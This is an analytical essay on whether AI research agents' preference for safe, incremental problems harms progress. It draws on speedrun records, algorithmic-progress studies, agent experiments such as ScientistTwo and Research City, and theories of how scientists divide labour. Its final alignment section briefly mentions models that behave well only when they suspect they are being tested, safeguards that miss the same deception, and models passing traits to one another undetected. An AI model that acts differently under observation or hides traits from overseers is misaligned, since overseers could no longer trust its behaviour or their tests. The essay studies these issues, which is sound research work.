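The NanoGPT speedrun is a long public history of small gains adding up. Contestants use eight H100 processors to train a language model with 124 million parameters, and try to get its loss down to 3.28 as fast as they can. Loss here measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Contestants normally build on the code of the current record, so a new record shows how much a change adds to all the earlier ones, which largely avoids counting overlapping gains twice.

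The time fell from an initial 45 minutes in May 2024 to about 86 seconds by March 2026, a 31-fold speedup over nearly 80 records. If all the records had contributed equally, each would have cut the time by a little over 4%, close to the 5% in the example.

The records varied a lot in size. An early one made training about 30% faster by adopting a newly released software library for attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others. From January 2025 to April 2026, no record cut training time by more than 8%. Much of the early progress came from techniques that researchers elsewhere already used, so the contest produced less new knowledge than the total suggests.

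The list of records omits failed attempts and covers one small model with one fixed target. The best evidence that speedrun gains can matter elsewhere is Muon, which a contestant invented for the third record. Muon is an optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. *Aster* (2026) points out that developers later used it to train Kimi K2, a far larger model. But Muon was a new method rather than a minor adjustment, so its success is weak evidence that the many smaller records would also help a large model.

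### Estimates for the whole field

Other researchers have tried to measure algorithmic progress across the field, meaning how much less computing a model needs to reach a given level of performance because methods have improved. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, or two- to threefold a year on average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, counting only the most efficient model to reach each level and including training done after a model's first stage of learning from text.

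AI companies can see their own progress more directly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number.

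These totals suggest that better methods are more than a minor part of progress, but they don't measure the size of the individual steps. A sixfold gain in a year could come from 35 changes that each save 5%, or from two that each make training about 2.4 times as efficient.

The totals for algorithmic progress may also include gains from better training data, because researchers usually count any improvement that extra computing does not explain, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of data and algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly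 easy benchmarks.

Newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gain from recipes averages about 24% a year, which four or five improvements of 5% each could produce. That is consistent with small improvements slowly adding up, but each recipe combines a year of changes, and a single change might have accounted for most of that year's gain. The training runs were also small, and the companies' unpublished methods may have improved faster.

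Progress has recently sped up for at least one company. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. One important discovery could explain this acceleration, but so could larger budgets or many changes that arrived together.

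### A few changes that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to break the 22,000-fold gain into the changes that produced it, and it argues against the idea that small improvements add up to progress. It measures the gain of a new method over an old one as f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to do as well as the old one does with C.

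The first experiments used a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. They varied one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way of encoding word order, and measured how much computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of these changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older kind of network, would have made the modern model 21.7 times as efficient. When Gundlach and colleagues measured all the changes together, it was 7.9 times as efficient, which is about three doublings instead of the predicted 4.4. If the thirty changes in the opening example overlapped to the same degree, their combined gain would be a factor of about 2.8 instead of 4.7.

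Next, the researchers trained models of different sizes to see which gains grew with scale. The part of a model's loss that training can remove tends to fall as a power of the computing used, roughly as aC^(−α). If a new method and an old one have different exponents, the gain follows

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - \alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

The new method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale if its exponent equals the old method's, and a proportion that grows with the computing budget if its exponent is larger.

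Modern Transformers and Transformers with 2017 features had almost the same exponent. The LSTM, an older network that reads text one step at a time, had a smaller exponent. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one.

A second change also mattered more at larger scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a growing computing budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the rule allotted too little to text, and that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction, then extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a leading model in 2023.

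| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Dividing the budget better between model and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the smaller changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Because gains multiply, the shares are shares of the logarithm. Two changes account for 88% of the total, which leaves little for accumulation.

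The calculation depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the compute figure for 2023 is about a million times the level at which the fitted curves begin. The researchers also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and they say better settings might narrow the gap. But the two changes still made up most of the total when the researchers varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction.

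*Algorithmic progress in language models* reached a different conclusion about scale. It found only very small changes in the scaling exponents when its statistical model allowed them to vary over time. But that evidence comes from historical models that differed in many ways at once, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compared networks under controlled conditions. Their experiments are better evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, though not of its exact size by 2023.

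Gundlach and colleagues also account for only a 3,360-fold gain out of the full 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data could explain it, as could many small improvements that they did not test. Even if it all came from small improvements, the two large changes would make up 72% of the logarithm of the full gain. Small improvements would then have contributed a gain of about 17-fold, which is modest beside the total but would still save a lot of money on computing.

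Small changes can also make training more stable and reliable. Some of those that Gundlach and colleagues tested did this while saving little computing power, and a laboratory may be unable to complete a very large training run without them.

Researchers can produce a large effect without setting out to do something radical. The Transformer relied on attention and residual connections, which researchers already used in other networks. The better way of dividing the budget came from remeasuring something an earlier paper had measured. That work was incremental in its question and much of its method, but it had more effect than all the smaller changes in the table combined.

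*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the finding but suggests another reason for it. Developers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected their budgets to grow. If so, the pattern partly reflects their choice of what to look for, and researchers with fixed budgets might find more improvements that work at any scale.

Measured progress also depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a mixture-of-experts Transformer appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because budgets grow, but it stays at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare new methods with recent ones every few months, in which case this effect would barely inflate their own estimates.

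### Gains that shrink under fair tuning

Some published improvements have nearly vanished when other researchers tuned the older method with equal care. Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step of training changes the weights. Authors have more reason to find good settings for their own method than for the one they want to beat.

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2018), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom used an automatic search to tune several kinds of language model, and standard LSTMs outperformed newer designs that were supposed to have replaced them. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found a similar result in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) for methods that train a network to recognise which images are alike. Papers from the previous four years had often reported more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods,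 but under equal conditions the improvements were marginal at best.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested many published changes to the Transformer in a single codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve it. Most of the changes that helped were minor or had been developed in that same codebase. A gain may therefore depend on the code around it, which makes it harder to add up improvements from many papers.

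Newer checks concern optimizers. With the right settings, a simple optimizer called SGD trains Transformers almost as well as the more complex Adam, according to a 2025 study by Srećković and colleagues that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Researchers had long believed SGD was much worse. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues carefully tuned ten optimizers, including Muon, at four model sizes. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as a standard version of Adam for a model with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for one with 1.2 billion. Earlier work had reported that some of the newer optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

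So Muon works in large models, but much of the advantage it has at the speedrun's model size may disappear as models get larger. Given the checks, it is more realistic to assume that ten of the thirty changes are real improvements than that all thirty are. But the checks cover only a few areas, and researchers may have picked those areas because the published gains already looked doubtful.

### ScientistTwo's improvements on published results

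Some systems are designed to make small improvements. *Automated Machine Learning Research via Agentic Exploration with Human Oversight* describes one for "automated incremental machine learning research", which invents network components and compares them with established ones. The largest set of such results comes from ScientistTwo, an agent system from Google. It beat the published method on 86 of 107 problems from recent conference papers, with an average relative improvement of 25.2%.

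*ScientistTwo* explains that, for each problem, the system lists the weaknesses of the published method and writes ideas for overcoming them. It tries the most novel ideas first, on part of the benchmark and then on all of it. It uses the results to revise its ideas, and stops when it has enough successes or reaches a fixed number of rounds. Finally, it selects the best idea and runs ablations to find which parts help.

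The system's projects addressed incremental questions because people chose the problems, but its methods were not necessarily incremental, since the most novel ideas were tried first. The results show that an agent can produce measured improvements in many areas of AI.

The way the system tests ideas could make the gains look larger than they are. When a promising idea falls short, another agent adjusts the idea's settings and code and tries again. The outline of the procedure includes no such step for the published method, which the system only reproduces. The original authors presumably tuned their method, but probably with less computing power and fewer attempts. Selecting the best of several ideas by their benchmark results also favours ideas that scored well by chance.

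The system partly protects against this by testing ideas on several datasets with several performance measures, so an idea has to do more than raise one score. The researchers also reran the released code to confirm every reported number, and checked that the solutions followed the task's rules (*ScientistTwo*). Those checks make it unlikely that the numbers are mistaken or invented, but rerunning a method on the same benchmark cannot show that it would help on a different one.

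The average is also hard to interpret. A drop in errors from 4% to 3% is a relative improvement of 25%, and so is a rise in accuracy from 40% to 50%. A few very large gains could raise the average well above the typical gain. The 86 improvements also don't multiply as speedrun records do, because they apply to separate problems in fields as different as robotics and privacy.

### Agents on the speedrun

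The speedrun is a better test of whether agents' gains combine. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents one record and asked them to reproduce the next record's speed-up. Agents running on models such as o3-mini usually fell short, even with a detailed explanation of the code changes people had made.

By early 2026, AI systems had helped to set official records. *Aster* lists three, in which the systems Locus, Hiverge and Aster cut the time by 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. Aster's record came from using the processors' memory more efficiently. Several human records from the same period cut the time by no more than these did. Since contestants build each record on the last, the AI systems' gains added to the existing ones, though together they came to less than 4%.

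The company Prime Intellect ran much larger experiments on another track of the contest, where entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings and try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex and Claude Code carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

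The agents reached their results mostly by combining methods that people had published, some of them during the experiment. They tuned and combined these methods well but needed new human records to keep improving. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The researchers stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to restart an agent or move it away from a method it kept pursuing.

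Both agents tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code remove components one at a time and retune some settings, the result improved by about 20 steps because some components had been making it worse. The agents also rejected some new optimizers before trying a suitable learning rate for them, so poor tuning can hide real gains as well as create false ones.

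A second experiment, from August, removed the agents' internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs with 18 models. Agents started from a tuned baseline, and a result counted only if the average loss over eight training runs was low enough that luck was unlikely to explain it.

| Entry | Steps to reach the target loss |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,290 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 |
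| Kimi K3 | 2,930 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 |
| Best human entry | 2,600 |

Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human entry in just under nine days. But the comparison with people is rough, because many contestants built the human result over months and could read one another's work. The table also shows each model's best run, and two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day.

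The winning methods all resembled ones already in the literature, and no run produced a fundamentally new one. Almost every model found similar ideas, so the models differed mainly in how carefully they tested them. The weaker models dropped a method after a single bad run, while the stronger ones repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed methods when the rest of the program changed.

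The effect of each change could depend on the others. Kimi K3 removed two components that had given it an earlier record, after a new form of normalisation made them useless. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. Testing each change once and keeping those that helped would have missed those pairs and kept the useless components. Fable 5's small improvements added up to 17% fewer steps, but only with continual retesting of the full setup.

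It is less certain whether any of this would help a larger model. Both experiments trained only the 124-million-parameter model, and Prime Intellect says methods from this kind of contest may not work at scale or be useful in real training. Muon, an earlier speedrun method, did both, but it was a new optimizer, and the agents found nothing comparable.

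## Whether preferring tractable problems is a defect

Critics who call AI research agents too cautious usually mean that the caution does harm. The charge depends on four claims:

1. Agents give more weight to tractability than comparable people do.
2. They therefore choose projects with a lower expected value.
3. Nobody else does the important work that agents pass over.
4. The loss grows when many agents make similar choices.

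Nobody has established that agents prefer tractable problems more strongly than human researchers do. Agents narrow their aims early in open-ended projects and combine known work more often than people do, but no study has offered agents and people the same choice between a safer project and a more important one. People also prefer ideas that will probably work. Even if agents do have the stronger preference, it is a defect only if it causes a loss that nobody else makes up for.

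### Odds, value and cost

One way to compare projects is to multiply the probability p of success by the value V of a success, and divide by the cost c:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p \times V}{c}$$

Suppose two projects require the same resources. One has an 80% chance of a result worth 1, so its expected value is 0.8. The other has a 5% chance of a result worth 30, so its expected value is 1.5. An agent maximizing expected value should choose the second project, even though it will probably fail. But an agent could end up with the safer project in several ways.

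| How the agent scores the projects | Safer project | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| It has the right figures | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 |
| It values the long shot's result at 10 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 |
| It puts the long shot's chance at 2% | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 |
| It counts any finished paper as worth 1 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |

Someone who saw only the choice could not tell the last three cases apart. An agent that values the important result at 10 uses the right rule, and its mistake is in estimating value, not in preferring tractable problems. Telling it to take more risks would not help, because it might then pick a project that is unlikely to succeed and whose result is worth only 1, which is worse than the safe project. An agent that counts all papers equally puts a definite result ahead of an important one, but it may only be following instructions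 to deliver a paper.

In the Station experiments by Du and Chung, each agent had to explain the scientific value of its proposal in writing. An expert later rated most of a group of those proposals as unimportant, so the explanations were often wrong. The experiments don't show whether such explanations are more often honest mistakes or excuses for an easy choice.

The example also assumes that a failure uses as much of the budget as a success. Suppose an agent can recognise a failure after spending a fifth of the budget. Average spending then falls to 0.84 of the budget for the safer project and 0.24 for the long shot, which raises their scores to 0.95 and 6.25. The long shot now scores higher even if the agent values its result at only 10. Agents that can test an idea in hours should therefore attempt more long shots than people who need months. They benefit only if they use the remaining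 budget for another attempt, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested left more than half of their model budgets unspent.

### Soluble problems and important ones

The Nobel-winning biologist Peter Medawar defended choosing problems that can be solved. If politics is the art of the possible, he wrote, research is "the art of the soluble". Nobody admires a scientist for failing at problems beyond their competence, he argued in a passage that Taylor quotes in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (1991).

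Medawar advised researchers to rule out the problems they can't solve and then choose the most important of the rest, not the easiest. In the same passage, he wrote, "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve." In another passage, which Farnam Street quotes, he warned that dull problems yield dull answers. He also rejected the common advice to study whatever seems most interesting, because almost any problem becomes interesting to someone who studies it deeply enough. An agent that picks a minor question and then finds reasons to care about it has made this mistake.

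The mathematician Richard Hamming was known for asking scientists what the important problems in their field were and why they were not working on them. *The Hamming Question* reprints his explanation of why he and his colleagues never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity. Success at any of these would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, but Hamming counted a problem as important only if "you have a reasonable attack". *The Hamming Question* also reports that he thought average scientists spent almost all their time on problems they did not expect to be important, even by that standard.

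Medawar and Hamming would both reject some projects that the formula favours. A one-in-a-million chance at a result worth ten million scores 10, far above either project in the example, but nobody can estimate such odds. Requiring a reasonable way to attack the problem rules out such projects. So an agent that turns down a famous problem because it sees no way to begin is following good advice. It makes a mistake if it takes the first problem it can solve without looking for a more important one that it could also solve.

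### Dividing the work

A field doesn't need every researcher to take risks, as long as somebody does. Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a choice can be rational for each scientist and still bad for their community. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, and most geologists rejected the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory.

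His main example is a group of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. Everyone agrees that one method is likelier to work, so everyone uses it. If it fails, nobody finds the structure. Suppose there are N chemists and n of them use the likelier method. In one version of the model, a method's chance of success rises quickly with the first few users and then levels off:

$$P_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

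Here p_i is the highest chance that method i can reach, and k measures how much each extra person helps. If the two methods cannot both succeed, the community has the best chance when

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

For 20 chemists, two methods with maximum chances of success of 0.6 and 0.3, and k = 0.2, the formula gives 11.7, so about 12 chemists should use the first method and 8 the second.

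| How the 20 chemists divide | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|
| All 20 use the likelier method | 59% |
| 12 and 8, the best division | 79% |
| 15 and 5, if each wants a prize | 76% |

The prize helps because everyone using a successful method has an equal chance of winning it, so chemists leave a crowded method when a smaller group offers better odds. With these numbers, they stop moving when there are 15 chemists on one method and 5 on the other. By pursuing the prize for themselves, the chemists recover most of what the group lost when everyone chose the better method.

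The same reasoning suggests that people could make up for cautious agents. If agents crowd into tractable problems, people can earn less credit there and have more reason to try hard ones. But this may not happen by itself, because some methods Kitcher considers work only once enough people use them. In a large community, one person who switches to such a method gains nothing, so everyone can end up keeping the old one. His remedy is for a laboratory head to move a whole group at once, which a company with a thousand agents could do with a single instruction.

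The model assumes that scientists know the odds and where everyone else is working, which Kitcher defends as an idealisation. Michael Weisberg criticises the model in his project *Division of Cognitive Labor*. He instead treats research approaches as points on a landscape whose heights scientists discover only by exploring it. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good division depends on institutions as well as on individuals responding to one another. For example, funders can pay for work that no individual would choose.

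Some evidence suggests that people have not automatically moved to neglected questions as AI has made well-studied ones easier. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others. The range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.63% as they adopted AI. The analysis covered people using AI tools, not agents choosing projects, so it provides little evidence about agents' own preferences.

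Agents could also do some of the risky work themselves. Bisht and colleagues think capable AI scientists could help with the long, risky projects that human careers discourage. An agent has no career to protect, but whether it takes more risks than a doctoral student depends on what its operator asks for and pays for.

### Why quick results crowd out uncertain work

A group can also drift away from uncertain work without anyone deciding to. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, uses "exploitation" for refining what already works and "exploration" for trying new possibilities. Exploration alone leaves a group with undeveloped ideas, and exploitation alone can leave it stuck with a method that is good but not the best.

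Exploiting a familiar method brings faster, clearer and more certain results than exploring new ones. Each success also makes people better at the method, which makes the next success more likely. Eventually they may be so good at an inferior method that a better one looks worse because they have hardly practised it. A company could make the same mistake if it kept whichever agents finished the most papers each month, because agents working on longer questions would have little to show.

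March also simulated an organisation of 50 people with beliefs about 30 facts that nobody could check directly. People gradually adopted the organisation's official beliefs, while the organisation revised those beliefs to match the people who knew more than it did. Eventually everyone held the same beliefs, which were not always true. On average, these final beliefs were more accurate when people adopted the official ones slowly, because the organisation could learn only from people who disagreed with it.

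In the extreme case, an organisation of fifty identical people would copy their beliefs, right and wrong, and then have nothing more to learn. With the starting conditions in March's simulation, it would end up right about only a third of the facts. Fifty copies of one language model are less alike than that, because they give varied answers and can learn from different experiments, but how much they vary matters in practice.

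### Many agents with similar ideas

*Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of work on Kitcher's problem, concludes that many of the benefits of dividing scientific work come from differences among researchers. Bisht and colleagues tested how much language models differ in the hypotheses they propose. They gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology, and asked each model for ten new hypotheses extending each paper.

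To count distinct ideas, they used a score that would be 10 if ten hypotheses were completely different and 1 if they were identical.

| Source of ten hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten different models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Using ten models instead of one therefore added less than one distinct idea. None of the papers came from mainstream machine learning research. Nobody asked ten scientists to extend the same papers, so people's hypotheses might also have been similar to one another. In the machine learning comparisons, however, whole communities of people produced more varied ideas than agents did.

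Agents that make similar choices waste effort when they duplicate one another's work. If 100 agents each take a different safe project from the earlier example, the expected total value of their results is 80. If they all take the same project, their results are worth at most 1, because repeating a finding adds nothing new.

Agents may also share a blind spot. If 20 agents try to reach an important result by independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

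$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

If all 20 agents take the same route and succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 5%. But if they are all cautious and choose different projects, they lose no more per agent than one cautious agent would. So a shared preference for safe work is not enough to show that the loss grows with the number of agents, because that depends on how much their projects overlap.

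People also follow fashions and make the same mistakes as one another. Bisht and colleagues accept this but reply that an AI system should be compared with science as a whole, where reviewers and rival groups can expose a mistake. Asking a second model is a much weaker check if it tends to propose the same things as the first.

### Whether variety improves results

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol Estapé and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do better when their ideas vary more. Across 11,000 attempts at the machine learning competitions in MLE-bench, agents whose first ideas covered more kinds of model tended to score higher. But better agents may simply have more varied ideas, without the variety causing their higher scores, so the researchers also tested the effect directly in an experiment on 22 of the competitions.

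In one experiment, researchers took two agents whose instructions normally encouraged varied ideas and told them to propose similar ones instead. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points for one agent and 8.4 for the other. About half of the drop came from two competitions in which the agents with less variety kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and running out of time. The original agents sometimes had the same trouble, but they had other ideas to try.

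Variety therefore helped partly by compensating for the agents' weakness at programming. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this benefit to shrink as agents improve. Their experiment used DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025, so the benefit may already be smaller for newer models.

FML-bench, in which agents try to improve existing methods for problems such as privacy and continual learning, has produced two different answers about whether broad exploration helps. In its first version, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) found that agents that explored broadly did better. More variety went with larger improvements on six of the eight tasks and smaller ones on the other two. But the agents differed in more than strategy. Claude Code, which explored least broadly, also ran on a different language model from the others and stopped, on average, after only 7% of its planned steps.

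The second version, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), removed most of these differences by giving six agents the same language model, code editor and limit of 100 steps on 18 tasks. Over 324 runs, the variety of an agent's solutions had almost no correlation with its final improvement (0.012). Agents did slightly better when they moved farther from the original code and kept to a few main directions. Autoresearch, one of the two best agents, simply makes a change, keeps it if the score rises and otherwise undoes it.

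Zou and colleagues think that the best strategy depends on how common improvements are. Autoresearch can collect small changes one after another when many of them help, but it gets stuck when few do. They built an agent that starts the same way and branches out when progress stops. Its average improvement was 0.208, compared with 0.192 for Autoresearch, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. The lead is small, but it agrees with the biomedical finding that staying close to known molecules works well while a field is young and becomes inefficient later.

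Both benchmarks give agents a fixed task and a fixed way of scoring it, so they can show whether varying the method helps, but not whether varying the question does. An agent soon learns from the score that a method has failed, but it gets no such signal when a question was not worth answering.

### Leaving the questions to people

If agents are good at tractable work and poor at judging importance, people could choose the questions and leave the rest to agents. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 mostly came about this way. Zhong and colleagues found that assigning topics also helps agents cover a wider range of tasks.

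The arrangement becomes harder to maintain as the number of projects grows. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a system of about ten thousand agents that share one pool of computing power. One person, called the mayor, announces a topic and a budget. A few hundred lead agents each decide whether to propose a project, and three AI judges score the proposals for method, value and boldness.

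The mayor began with a broad request to improve the pretraining of language models, the stage in which they learn from large amounts of text. The agents settled on growing a large model from a smaller trained one. One group reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computation, but other groups that tested the idea did not all agree, and outside experts have not reviewed the papers. The overlap between projects was useful because a single study would not have revealed this disagreement.

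The mayor chose the topic, but the agents chose the approach. Each of the mayor's later requests responded to the papers the agents had written, so the requests narrowed as the agents' work did. A person who sets questions this way may gradually adopt the agents' idea of what matters.

Agents also produce more than people can read. One small request drew nearly a hundred proposals. At half an hour each, a person would need more than a week of full-time work to judge them, before any agent had written a paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran far fewer agents and still could not check everything the agents produced. So people can choose the questions for a few dozen projects, but for thousands they can only set a general direction and must let agents choose the individual projects.

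The operator can at least decide how much risk the agents should take. Research City has "mavericks" that propose uncertain projects, "followers" that extend promising results and "skeptics" that try to refute them. The designers can change the proportions, which no human funding agency can easily do. It is not yet clear how well this works. The judge that rated boldness scored proposals about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other two judges. Asaria and colleagues say that either bold proposals were scarce or the judge was too harsh.

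### Alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, including when nobody is checking. Some of its questions have an established measure, such as how often a model complies with hostile prompts, but others have none, such as whether a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. Agents that prefer tractable problems will tend to choose questions with established measures, and there are reasons to think this does more harm in alignment than elsewhere in machine learning.

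The main reason is that a wrong estimate of importance is harder to correct. Du and Chung give an example from interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. A complete list of the weights and computations in one part of a network would describe that part accurately, but researchers would much prefer an insightful explanation of how it works. No objective score captures the difference.

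Bisht and colleagues warn of a related problem in the natural sciences, the McNamara fallacy, in which institutions measure what is easy to measure and end up acting as if nothing else existed. They make an exception for mathematics, where a proof checker can find an error within seconds. Alignment questions without a score are closer to the natural sciences than to mathematics, and some may be even harder to check, because there may be no experiment that could settle them, even in principle.

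Small improvements to safeguards may also add up less reliably than small improvements to training speed. Thirty changes that each make training slightly faster can save a lot of time even if a few fail. But if thirty safeguards all miss the same kind of deception, together they still do nothing to prevent it, and a company might release the model sooner because its test scores improved.

Neglecting tractable work, however, would not solve the harder questions. By Hamming's standard, a question with no reasonable attack is not yet worth working on. Taken literally, that would rule out the central questions of any new field, since somebody has to find the first approach to them. Tractable experiments are one way to look for that first approach. For example, people worried that one model might pass on its traits to another undetected, and research on subliminal learning made this an effect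 that researchers can measure.

Du and Chung gave Station's agents this topic without a target score, along with another open question, why models that interpret images sometimes describe things that are not there. Some of the agents' findings closely matched ones that researchers published after the agents' training data ended. Du and Chung conclude that agents can make meaningful progress without a score to guide them. This is the best evidence against treating alignment as a special case, but Du and Chung picked out the findings by hand from one run on each topic, so people still judged which findings mattered.

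Station's agents were worse at altering the box-pushing program's plans than at detecting them, and they did not discover that it plans both forwards and backwards. This suggests that agents might leave out work a safety researcher would need, since detecting a harmful plan is of limited use without a way to change it.

People would therefore have to choose many of the questions in alignment, although they do not always agree on them. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, researchers sometimes disagreed about which safety proposal was better, but their verdicts matched one another's more often than Claude Fable 5's matched theirs.

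In Research City, an agent that declines a request must write a full argument against doing the work, and the system keeps that argument. A person could send out alignment questions that have no score and read the refusals. If agents repeatedly declined the same question because it had no clear measure of success, that would be a good reason to give it to people. Asaria and colleagues do not report trying this with alignment questions.
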